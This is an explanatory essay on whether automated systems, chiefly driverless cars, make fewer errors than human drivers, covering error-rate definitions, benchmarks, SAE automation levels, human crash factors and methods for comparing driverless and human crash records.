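# Whether machines are safer than people at driving and other high-stakes tasks, and what that implies for delegation

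## What does it mean for a machine to outperform a person, and what is delegated?

Automated systems now do work in which a mistake can injure or kill. Driverless cars carry paying passengers in several American cities, software helps to read medical scans and score defendants before trial, and some weapons can select and attack a target without further human action. People did all of this work first and still do most of it, which raises the question of whether they or the machines make fewer mistakes. Driverless cars have now driven enough to attempt an answer for driving, though most of that driving was done by one company in a handful of cities. There is far less public evidence about weapons.

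The case for machines usually begins with human failings. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, advertises a technology that "never gets drunk, tired, or distracted". David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, drew the same contrast in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), saying that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". NetChoice's *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn’t Human* gives the industry version, that the technology "removes that failure mode from the vehicle entirely". The argument is that machines should decide because they do not tire, drink or look at a phone, and so make fewer errors.

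Neither conclusion follows automatically. A machine that cannot get drunk will cause no drunken crashes, but it may misread a scene that any sober person would understand, and a list of human failings doesn't show how often that happens. We can only tell whether the machine makes fewer errors overall by counting them, and the result depends on what we include in the count.

### Error rate, benchmark and domain

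An error rate is a number of harmful events divided by exposure, which is the amount of activity in which those events could have happened:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{harmful events}}{\text{exposure}}$$

Suppose a firm's driverless delivery vans cover 10 million miles in a town in one year. The firm logs 40 collisions, 10 of them bad enough that a driver would ordinarily call the police. Police records for the town's human drivers show 2 collisions per million miles. The vans have 1 police-reportable collision per million miles, or "50% fewer crashes" than people. But if a critic compares all 40 logged collisions with the same police records, the vans' rate is 4 per million miles and they look twice as dangerous as people, because the firm's log includes minor collisions that the police records mostly leave out. To avoid this kind of mismatch, IIHS restricted its own comparison to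 crashes that a person would typically report.

The comparison also depends on whether crashes are counted per mile or per delivery. Suppose the vans avoid turning across oncoming traffic, and so drive three miles for each delivery where a human courier drives one. If couriers crash at the town's usual rate, a million deliveries produce 3 reportable collisions by van and 2 by courier, even though the vans crash half as often per mile. Crashes per mile are the standard measure of road safety, and a sensible one when the machine drives the same routes a person would. But a town council deciding whether to let vans replace couriers should probably look at crashes per delivery, because the number of parcels will stay roughly the same while the miles driven increase.

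The human benchmark is the crash or error rate of the people with whom analysts compare the machine. So far it has been the town's average, which includes people who drive drunk or while texting. Suppose that drivers who are sober, rested and attentive have only 0.8 reportable collisions per million miles. The vans, at 1, have fewer collisions than the average driver but more than a careful one. The right benchmark depends on whose driving the vans would replace, so beating the average is little reassurance to a firm that already employs careful couriers.

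Waymo has used both kinds of benchmark. Its public safety page compares the crash rate of its rider-only miles (its term for miles with no human driver in control) with human crash rates on surface streets. *Waymo suggests its autonomous cars may be superhumanly safe*, from Inside Autonomous Vehicles, describes an earlier exercise in which the company modelled how an unimpaired driver who never looks away from the danger would have handled a set of real crashes. The company noted that such a driver "simply does not exist in the human population". The model is still useful because it distinguishes driving better than a careful person from merely not being drunk, which a comparison with the average driver does not.

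The operating domain is the set of places, roads, weather and speeds for which a system is designed and in which its record was made. SAE International, which sets technical standards for the car industry, formally defines an "operational design domain" in *J3016* (2021) as the conditions under which a system is specifically designed to function, including limits of geography, weather, time of day and type of road. The standard gives narrow examples, such as a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour, and a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away along a prescribed route.

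Now suppose the vans run only in dry daylight. The town's human drivers do four-fifths of their miles in those conditions, with 0.75 reportable collisions per million miles, and the rest at night or on wet and icy roads, with 7 per million. Their overall rate is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 7 = 2 per million, twice the vans' rate of 1. But in dry daylight, the vans' rate is a third higher than the human drivers'. The vans appeared safer only because they avoided the more dangerous conditions, and they have no record to show how they would perform in them.

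The boundary of a domain can also be imprecise. SAE International gives the example of a highway system that needs clearly visible lane lines. If the lines are faded for a short stretch, the system keeps driving by other means, such as following a digital map or the vehicle in front. If they stay faded for longer, it signals the person in the driver's seat to take over. The system determines when conditions are bad enough to do this, so a person who hands over the driving may also be handing over the judgement of whether the machine is still fit to drive.

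### Degrees of delegation

Delegation here means letting a machine make and carry out a decision without a person approving that decision. A good deal of automation falls short of that. Take a hospital pump that controls the dose of a drug:

- The pump displays a suggested dose, and a nurse sets whatever dose she thinks right. The machine advises.
- The pump proposes a dose and waits, changing nothing until the nurse presses a button. The machine acts after approval.
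- The pump announces a new dose and starts it after ten seconds unless the nurse cancels. The machine acts while a person can intervene.
- The pump changes the dose and keeps a log. The machine acts alone.

Delegation in the strict sense begins when a machine acts unless someone halts it, rather than waiting for approval. If the nurse is called away, a pump that needs approval does nothing, while one that needs only the absence of a veto gives the dose it has chosen. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Humanwashing*, asking whether a machine acts unless halted or requires a positive instruction.

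A single system can sit at several points on this scale, because most tasks contain more than one decision. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions a machine might take over (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can be automated to a different degree. They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a nurse who used to set doses now watches a pump, and that job can go wrong in different ways.

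Driving also divides into layers. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, describe three nested ones: strategic (choosing a destination and route), tactical (handling lane changes and junctions), and operational (steering and braking from moment to moment). A passenger in a driverless taxi still chooses the destination but delegates the tactical and operational layers, where crashes happen.

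### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Much public discussion of delegation uses looser terms, in which a person is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The phrase comes from engineering, where a control loop is a circuit in which sensors measure a process and a controller corrects it. Merat and colleagues trace one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, in which a computer could direct the planes without the human controller.

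In debates about weapons, the phrases match the scale above fairly well. In 2012, Human Rights Watch used "in the loop" for robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command" (quoted in DiNapoli 2026, *The End of the Loop*), which corresponds to action after approval. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) describes a weapon with a human "on the loop" as one that selects targets and fires under the oversight of an operator who can stop it, and a weapon with the human "out of the loop" as one that does so without human input. The American military's definition at the time counted both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons as autonomous.

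The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" have different meanings for cars than for weapons. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) defines a human in the loop as a human driving, and a human on the loop as a safety driver who can override the system at any time. Merat and colleagues add a condition about attention: a person is in the loop when controlling the car and monitoring the situation, on the loop when only monitoring, and out of the loop when not monitoring, even with both hands on the wheel. Their definition depends on what the person is doing, while the weapons definitions depend on what the person has the authority to do. An operator who has a working stop button but is looking at his phone is on the loop by the weapons definition and out of the loop by theirs.

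It can also be unclear which loop people mean when they say a human is "in the loop". *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics and AI, gives the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile that fighter aircraft carry. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and fires; the missile then switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates how to hit it. The human is in the loop for the decision to attack but not for the guidance. Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the metaphor for decision systems altogether, and call one typical definition, which requires human input "at some level", practically meaningless. They have a point, and it is safer to name the decision and then ask what the machine does if the person does nothing.

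### The SAE levels

The standard classification for road vehicles is SAE International's six levels of driving automation. The level depends on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and responds to it, and who takes over when something fails or the car is about to leave the conditions its system was designed for.

| Level and SAE name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over | Place on the scale of delegation |
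|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Person | Person | Person | None; the car may warn or brake briefly in an emergency |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Shared | Person | Person | Machine steers or controls speed while a person supervises |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | Machine | Person | Person | Machine does both while a person supervises |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | Machine | Machine | Person, when asked or when a failure is evident | Machine acts alone until the person must take over |
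| 4, High Driving Automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine acts alone within its domain |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine acts alone wherever a person could drive |

SAE International reserves "Driver Assistance" for Level 1, but people often use the term for Level 2 as well. Level 2 systems, which are on sale to the public, steer and control speed, but the driver must watch and be ready to take over at all times. Waymo's cars are Level 4. Level 3 vehicles are very rare, according to IIHS, and Level 5 vehicles do not yet exist.

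At Level 3, the person need not watch the road but must respond when the system alerts them. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without having monitored it. Merat and colleagues observe that such a driver is out of the loop by design, but doubt that this will always work in practice, because the driver may have to keep watching to be ready. A Level 4 car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop even if nobody responds, so it does not depend on the driver being ready.

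Even a Level 4 car gets human help with some decisions. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote worker sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed, so for that one decision the car acts only after a person approves. SAE International calls this "remote assistance", and the car still does all of the driving. If the remote worker steered or braked, SAE International would call it remote driving and would not count it as automation.

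A level describes how the work of driving is designed to be divided between a person and a machine. It doesn't measure safety or depend on how either one behaves. SAE International explains in its summary of the standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), that a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. By the same logic, a Level 4 car that crashed often would still be a Level 4 car. The level does, however, determine whose performance a crash rate measures. At Level 2, the rate measures a person and a machine together, so it cannot show how the machine would do alone. A rate from driverless Level 4 operation comes much closer to showing that, though remote workers deserve some of the credit.

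### From a lower error rate to a decision

With these terms the common argument can be set out in full. It needs four premises to reach the conclusion that a machine should decide:

1. The machine's error rate is lower than the human benchmark in its operating domain.
2. The measure captures the harms that matter.
3. The advantage survives wider use, changed conditions and opponents.
4. No objection to the machine's deciding stands apart from its error rate.

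Advocates usually defend the first premise, and the delivery vans show how easily someone can support it by choosing a favourable comparison. The second premise can be false even when the first is true. A van that stops and blocks an ambulance adds nothing to a count of collisions. The count can also fall if the machine prevents many scraped bumpers but causes a few more deaths.

The third premise is that a machine's past record predicts its future performance. The record covers miles already driven, on certain streets and with a certain number of vehicles, but a decision to delegate is about future miles. Ten thousand vans running the same software may all make the same mistake on the same morning, which ten thousand human drivers are unlikely to do. People may also learn to exploit the machine. If the vans always stop for a cardboard figure, thieves could use one to stop them. Such opponents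 are a nuisance on the road but normal in war, where a weapon's error rate on a test range may be a poor guide to its error rate against an enemy who is trying to raise it.

More miles and better data can in principle settle the first three premises, but not the fourth. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human inputs". For many people, as Human Rights Watch (2020) put it, delegating life-and-death decisions to such machines would cross "a moral red line". If they are right, a weapon that never struck the wrong person would still be objectionable. Few people have this objection to a machine braking at a traffic light, so the fourth premise may well hold for driving but not for autonomous weapons.

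An objection of this kind can also be weighed against safety, so that the machine may decide if it is safer by a wide enough margin. Someone who dislikes the idea that no one answers for a death on the road might accept the vans at half the human crash rate and refuse them at nine-tenths. Someone who treats the objection as absolute would refuse them however safe they were.

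## How often do human drivers fail, and how much is due to fatigue and distraction?

Most driving mistakes leave no record, because nothing comes of them: a driver drifts out of her lane, nobody is there, and she steers back. Deaths are the failures that governments count best. In the United States the count comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths for 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. Only 2014, at 1.08, had a lower rate. The decline has continued, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 16,750 deaths for the first half of 2026, a rate of 1.02 against 1.05 a year earlier. (Rates run higher in the second half of the year, so the 1.02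 is not comparable with the full-year 1.10.)

Even a count of deaths depends on definitions. NHTSA includes a death only if the crash happened on a public road and the victim died within 30 days. The National Safety Council, a non-profit group, includes deaths up to a year after the crash and crashes in places such as driveways and car parks. The council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* therefore gives 18,460 deaths for the same six months, 10% more than NHTSA's count.

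The death rate also varies from place to place. Great Britain had 1,624 road deaths in 2023 over about 334 billion vehicle miles, according to its Department for Transport. That is roughly 0.49 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.26 in the United States. Within the United States, NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. The national rate rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021, during the pandemic, and then fell again, though human eyesight and reflexes had not changed. There is no single "human" rate to compare machines with, because a death rate reflects speeds, roads, seat belts, the strength of cars and the speed of ambulances as well as drivers' mistakes.

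A fatal crash is very rare for any one driver. A rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is one death every 91 million miles. The average American driver covers about 13,500 miles a year, or 810,000 miles over 60 years of driving, which works out to about one death for every 112 driving lifetimes. People are very reliable per mile, but the death toll is high because together they drive more than three trillion miles a year.

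### How fatigue, distraction and alcohol impair driving

Before sleep-deprived drivers fall asleep, they react later, scan the road less and wander in their lane. They then start having microsleeps, involuntary lapses that they may not notice and that last from a fraction of a second to several seconds. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels 264 feet during a three-second microsleep with nobody steering or braking.

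Distraction can take a driver's eyes, hands or mind off the road. A driver who reads a text for five seconds at 55 miles per hour travels about 400 feet without looking at the road. A driver deep in a hands-free conversation may look straight at a brake light and still respond late. Such distractions are common. *Drivers' Braking Behavior Affected by Cognitive Distractions* cites a study of 557 American drivers who averaged 1.6 texts and 1.2 calls per hour of driving.

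Alcohol slows reactions too, and at 40 miles per hour a car travels 29 feet further for each extra half-second the driver takes to respond. Drinking also makes it harder to steer steadily while watching for hazards, and it weakens judgement, so a drunk driver may choose to go faster when he is least able to do so safely. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Compton and Berning, 2015) compared drivers who had crashed in Virginia Beach with drivers who passed the same places at the same time of day without crashing. A driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08%, the legal limit in most states, was about 4 times as likely to crash as a sober one, and a driver at 0.15% was about 12 times as likely.

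### What police records miss

Police can test for alcohol, so its role in fatal crashes is fairly well known. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports that 11,904 of the 39,254 deaths in 2024, about 30%, involved a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or higher. NHTSA has to estimate results for drivers who weren't tested.

No such test exists for drowsiness. A driver who nodded off is usually awake by the time an officer arrives and has good reason not to mention it, and in the worst crashes the driver has died. Claims Journal (2018) calls drowsy driving one of the most under-reported traffic safety issues for this reason. Distraction is nearly as hard to establish, because drivers can put their phones away before police arrive and daydreaming leaves no evidence. The National Safety Council's *Undercounted is Underinvested* attributes the limited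 knowledge of drivers' behaviour before crashes to incomplete crash report forms.

The official shares are correspondingly low. Police records link distraction to 3,275 road deaths in 2023, about 8% of the total. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy Driving Crashes* (2018) puts the official figure for drowsiness at only 1–2% of crashes. The foundation, a research charity set up by American motoring clubs, sought a better estimate using video from a "naturalistic" study, in which cameras and sensors recorded more than 3,500 people driving their own cars as usual for several months.

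AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety staff measured how much of the time drivers' eyes were closed in the three minutes before a crash. By that measure, 56 of 589 drivers (9.5%) were drowsy, Business Fleet reported. The share was closer to 11% in crashes with an injury, an inflated airbag or significant damage. Drowsiness was at least four times as common before these crashes as official statistics suggest. Researchers had started with 905 crashes, after excluding another 628 in which a tyre struck something at low risk. They dropped 204 of the 905 because they could not see the driver's eyes for long enough, and measured most of the rest.

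Dingus and colleagues (2016), in *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, used the same body of film to study distraction. They compared the seconds before 905 crashes with samples of uneventful driving. A visible distraction, such as a phone, a passenger or a sandwich, preceded about 68% of the crashes. But drivers were also doing something distracting in about half of the uneventful driving, so some of those crashes would have happened anyway. The share of crashes that a factor accounts for is roughly

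$$\text{share due to the factor} = \text{share of crashes in which it was present} \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{\text{relative risk}}\right)$$

where the relative risk compares driving with the factor to alert, attentive and sober driving. Dingus and colleagues estimated that distraction doubles the risk, which gives 0.68 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.34. Their own estimate was 36%. They also estimated that drowsiness multiplies risk by about 3.4, and with that figure the AAA Foundation's 9.5% shrinks to about 7%. This is rough, because the two teams identified drowsiness in different ways.

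These studies also have weaknesses. Most of the filmed crashes were minor, and many would never have been reported to the police. The study deliberately recruited extra young drivers, and Business Fleet notes that people under 25 were in 54% of the crashes. Volunteers who know they are being filmed probably drink less before driving, so the footage is a poor guide to alcohol's role in crashes. The best available estimates are that alcohol plays a part in about 30% of deaths, distraction accounts for perhaps a third of crashes, and drowsiness accounts for less than a tenth. These figures can't be added together because they cover different sets of crashes and because a driver can be drunk, tired and on the phone at once.

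### A caution from hospitals

If fatigue is a separate fault, it could be removed while everything else stayed the same. Hospitals have tried to do this with doctors in training. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan et al., 2004) compared two schedules for first-year doctors at a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, they regularly worked for 24 hours or more at a stretch. The other schedule abolished those shifts and cut the working week. Doctors on the traditional schedule made 36% more serious errors, 136 per 1,000 patient-days against 100.

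Landrigan later led a larger trial in six paediatric intensive care units, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020), which had the opposite result. Doctors whose shifts lasted no more than 16 hours made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, while those who worked the long shifts made 79. The doctors on short shifts also had more patients each, 8.8 on average against 6.7, and once the researchers adjusted for that, short shifts were no longer associated with more errors. Under the short shifts, errors rose in three units, fell in one and hardly changed in two.

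Most likely, fatigue does cause errors, as the Boston trial suggests, but the new schedule increased workload while reducing fatigue. Replacing a tired driver or soldier with a machine changes far more than a new shift pattern does. The machine perceives, predicts and decides differently, so nobody can calculate its error rate by subtracting tired people's errors from the human rate.

### The 94% figure

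NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page statistical note, summarizes a survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007. Investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, which NHTSA weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. For each one they normally chose a single "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, and could not determine it in the rest. Advocates of automation often cite this as a government finding that human error causes 94% of crashes, and infer that replacing human drivers would prevent nearly all of them.

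Of the driver errors, 41% were failures of recognition, such as inattention or not looking properly. Another 33% were bad decisions, such as driving too fast for a bend, and 11% were failures of control. Sleep and similar lapses made up 7%, and the rest were other errors.

The critical reason is often the last failure in a chain and, according to the note, is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes a case from the survey in which a 1993 Toyota Camry hit standing water on a downhill bend in the rain, spun across the road and struck a utility pole. The rear tyres had no tread left, so investigators attributed the critical reason to the vehicle, but they also recorded the wet road and a speed too high for the conditions. Better tyres, better drainage or a slower driver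 might each have prevented the crash, but the headline statistic counts only one factor per crash. Similarly, a safer junction might have prevented many of the crashes in the 94%.

People have cited the figure for claims it cannot support. A witness before Maine's legislature attached the note to testimony against vehicle inspections, arguing that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%. But NHTSA explains that the investigators did not inspect vehicles in detail and mostly recorded faults visible from outside.

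The sample is also limited. According to Mueller, it covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight in which someone called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed towing. That leaves out midnight to 6 a.m., when a larger share of drivers are drunk or sleepy. The survey also predates nearly all smartphone use, since the first iPhone went on sale in its last year.

Automation could prevent more or less than 94% of crashes. A cautious machine might have slowed down in the rain and prevented the Camry crash, which the survey counts among the 2% assigned to vehicles. But a machine can also misjudge a gap, just as a person can.

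### How many crashes would better perception prevent?

IIHS, the insurers' research body, used the same survey to estimate how many crashes a machine would avoid simply by perceiving better than people and never being drunk, ill or asleep. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) considered all the driver-related factors in each crash instead of only the last one. They sorted these factors into five types and assumed that the machine would prevent a crash if the driver was incapacitated or if the only errors were in perception.

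| Type of error | Examples | Share of crashes | Prevented by perception and alertness alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving, with no other type | Distraction, blocked view, hazard noticed too late | 23% | Yes |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, sleep | 10% | Yes |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% | No |
| Execution and performance | Wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrection | 23% | No |
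| Predicting | Misjudged gap or speed, wrong guess about another driver | 17% | No |

The result is 33%. The other 67% of crashes could remain. Many of those involved more than one of the last three types, so those rows add up to more than 67%. The claim that a machine never gets drunk, tired or distracted therefore applies to about a third of serious crashes. Whether a machine would prevent the rest depends on how it predicts, decides and steers.

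The estimate that self-driving cars would prevent only a third of crashes depends on strong assumptions. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains that the researchers imagined a future in which every vehicle drives itself, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions. Those assumptions raise the estimate, but the researchers also assumed that the machines would take the same risks as people, which lowers it. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group of self-driving companies and researchers, disputed the assumption about risk in a statement relayed by Slashdot's *Self-Driving Cars Would Only Prevent a Third of America's Crashes, Study Finds*. The group argued that automated cars could prevent more than the crashes caused by perception errors and incapacitation.

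The objection is partly fair, because a company can program a car to obey the speed limit. Speeding was a factor in 23% of crashes, all of them among the 67% that could remain. If keeping to a safe speed had prevented all of these, the share avoided would rise from 33% to 56%. If the machine also made no other planning or deciding errors, the share could reach 74%. Cicchino, who co-wrote the study, said it aimed to show what would happen if designers failed to deal with such errors. Passengers may not want designers to deal with them, because a car that slows down near crowds and in fog takes longer to arrive. Mueller warns that maximum safety will sometimes mean overruling the rider's preferences.

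Errors in prediction and execution are harder to fix with a rule. IIHS gives the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car could not be drunk or tired, but its software first had trouble identifying her as a pedestrian, then failed to predict that she would cross its path, and then failed to take the right evasive action.

### A few drivers account for much of the risk

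An average crash rate combines drivers with very different risks. Tefft (2017), in *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries and Deaths in Relation to Driver Age*, found that Americans aged 16 and 17 have about 4.5 times as many police-reported crashes per mile as those aged 30 to 59. But they drive so few miles that they raise the national average only a little.

Drunk drivers raise it much more. In NHTSA's roadside survey of 2013–14, 1.5% of drivers on weekend nights were at or above 0.08%, and the share across the whole week is surely smaller. Suppose that such drivers cover 1% of all miles. If 30% of deaths occur in crashes that involve them, the two death rates per 100 million miles are:

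$$\text{impaired: } \frac{0.30 \times 1.10}{0.01} = 33 \qquad\qquad \text{everyone else: } \frac{0.70 \times 1.10}{0.99} \approx 0.78$$

The national average of 1.10 is about 40% higher than the rate of 0.77 for everyone else. The 1% is a guess, but using half a percent instead would still give a rate that rounds to 0.77. The rate for drivers who are also rested and attentive must be lower still, but it is hard to say by how much because the film studies cover mostly minor crashes and these figures cover deaths.

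Because a small group has such a high rate, most drivers are safer per mile than the average, and a car that only matched the national death rate would be less safe than a sober driver. However, the 0.78 figure excludes every death in a crash with an impaired driver, including deaths of sober people in the other car. A sober person who switched to a safer machine would still face the danger from impaired drivers.

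## How can a driverless car's crash rate be compared with a person's?

A comparison of crash rates needs only four numbers, crashes and miles for the driverless fleet and crashes and miles for some group of human drivers, but each depends on choices that can change the result. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out good practice for making those choices. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, the study of crashes that have already happened. The checklist grew out of a two-day meeting in January 2024, and its writers came from IIHS, universities, the insurer Swiss Re, and Waymo and Cruise, two driverless-taxi companies that such studies evaluate. Its recommendations are fairly uncontroversial, though. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) summarizes them as matching crash outcomes with measures of exposure while accounting for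 geography, road type, operating conditions and operating domain.

### What counts as a crash

Data on driverless crashes come mainly from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. The order requires companies that NHTSA names to report certain crashes on public roads if an automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any physical impact with a road user or property that causes or allegedly causes any damage, injury or death. A car can be "involved" without touching anything if someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others. Companies have good reason to report whatever qualifies, because fines for failing to report run up to $27,874 per violation per day.

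The current reporting rule took effect on June 16, 2025. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. It reports less serious crashes the following month. Previously, these included any crash that damaged property. Now, if the damage is likely to be $1,000 or less, the company must report the crash only if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. For example, it must report a scratch if its driverless car rolls into a stationary car, but not if a human driver rolls into its stationary car.

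NHTSA made this change because minor crashes seldom help it find defects. But no set of human crash records covers minor crashes so unevenly, and Waymo (2025) announced in its safety data release notes that it would stop comparing its rate of all crashes, including minor ones, with a human rate. The company had already called that benchmark the least trustworthy one available.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects, not a program designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency declined to make companies report their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, according to IIHS, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, such as the share involving a single vehicle. This method doesn't require mileage,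 but it cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than people.

Even counting the crashes takes care, because two companies may report the same crash and one company may file several versions of a report. Jang reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 separate crashes that belonged in the analysis. Companies also describe driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "None" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered "Remote", so a researcher who searches only for "None" in the reports from 2021 to 2024 finds 455 crashes from Waymo and one from another company.

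### Correcting for crashes that people do not report

Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. Many don't report even those crashes, often to avoid a higher insurance premium. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. There are three ways to deal with the mismatch.

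One way to compare them is to exclude the driverless car's crashes that a person probably wouldn't have reported. IIHS researchers read through 736 crashes on public roads and judged that a reasonable person would probably have reported only 22% of them. They counted any crash in which an airbag inflated, but left out cases where someone complained of pain and then walked away. This takes judgement, but a seemingly objective rule, such as treating a towed vehicle as a sign of a serious crash, can mislead too, because companies recover a car that can't resume driving itself even if it is barely damaged. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was.

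Another way is to scale up the human count. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. If so, police records contain the other 68%, and the true number is

$$\text{all injury crashes} = \frac{\text{police-reported injury crashes}}{1 - 0.32} = \frac{\text{police-reported injury crashes}}{0.68}$$

Police records include 68 of every 100 injury crashes, so the police count has to be divided by 0.68 to estimate the total. Adding 32% to 68 would give only 90. Waymo applies this correction to its human benchmark for injury crashes, which raises it from about 2.56 to 3.77 crashed vehicles per million miles across its cities. A fleet with a rate of 3 would look 17% worse than people before the correction and 20% better after it. A fleet with a rate of 1 would look better than people either way, but by a larger margin after the correction.

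The 32% is a national estimate, drawn from police and insurance data and a telephone survey, and Waymo concedes that the share probably differs between cities. The estimate for minor crashes is much less certain. Waymo puts the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported at 60% in one place on its page and 69.7% in another, citing the same NHTSA study. Correcting for unreported crashes multiplies the police count by 2.5 under the first figure and by 3.3 under the second.

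The third way is to compare only outcomes that both sets of records capture well. Waymo uses crashes in which an airbag deployed and crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, and doesn't correct either for underreporting. People probably fail to report a few of these too, so the human rates may be slightly too low, which would make the machine look slightly worse than it is.

Injury counts are also hard to compare because driverless cars often travel empty, while a human-driven car always has at least one occupant who could be hurt. Jang found that nobody was inside the driverless car in 52% of driverless crashes. In the sample Jang used to study severity, 28% of the driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people in cars does reduce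 injuries, but that reduction doesn't come from better driving. Airbag crashes are a useful check because, as Waymo points out, its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

### Crashes or crashed vehicles

A crash between two cars counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. According to Waymo's page, the United States had 5,930,496 police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over about 3.2 trillion miles.

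$$\text{crash rate} = \frac{5.93 \text{ million}}{3.2 \text{ trillion miles}} \approx 1.9 \text{ per million miles}$$

$$\text{crashed-vehicle rate} = \frac{10.53 \text{ million}}{3.2 \text{ trillion miles}} \approx 3.3 \text{ per million miles}$$

A human crash rate can count crashes per mile or crashed vehicles per mile. Both are correct, but only the second is comparable with a fleet's record. When two human drivers collide, the national total includes the miles both of them drove, but when a driverless car collides with a human-driven one, the fleet's total includes only the driverless car's miles. Suppose every car, driverless or not, drives 100 miles and then hits another car. The human rate is one crash per 200 miles and the fleet's is one per 100, so the fleet appears twice as dangerous even though every car did the same thing. Counting crashed vehicles gives one per 100 miles for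 both groups.

Based on the 2022 figures, a fleet exactly as safe as the average American driver would be in 3.3 crashes per million miles. It would seem 78% worse if compared with 1.9, the rate when each crash is counted once, however many vehicles are involved. This is an easy mistake because official summaries usually give the number of crashes rather than the number of vehicles in them.

The mistake is larger when someone also uses uncorrected federal reports, which include many bumps that would rarely appear in a police record. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo reports (leaving out those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mile per hour. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates that Waymo's raw reports in four cities amount to between 4.8 and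 6.3 per million miles. Comparing that range with 1.9 makes the fleet look roughly three times as dangerous as people.

To match the police data, Waymo also excludes its cars when they are legally parked, and crashes in which nothing touched its car, since police records don't list untouched vehicles. If a driverless car stops abruptly and two cars behind it swerve into each other, that crash is therefore missing from the comparison. Crashes that human drivers cause in this way are missing too, so the omission matters only if machines cause them more often than people do, which cannot be determined from these records.

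A count of crashes also doesn't show how many people each crash hurt. The federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash, so a crash that injures five people counts the same as one that injures one person.

Scanlon and colleagues also recommend stating crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. In their hypothetical example, one system drives 1 million miles per crash where people drive 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where people drive 250,000. Both systems drive 250,000 more miles per crash than people do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

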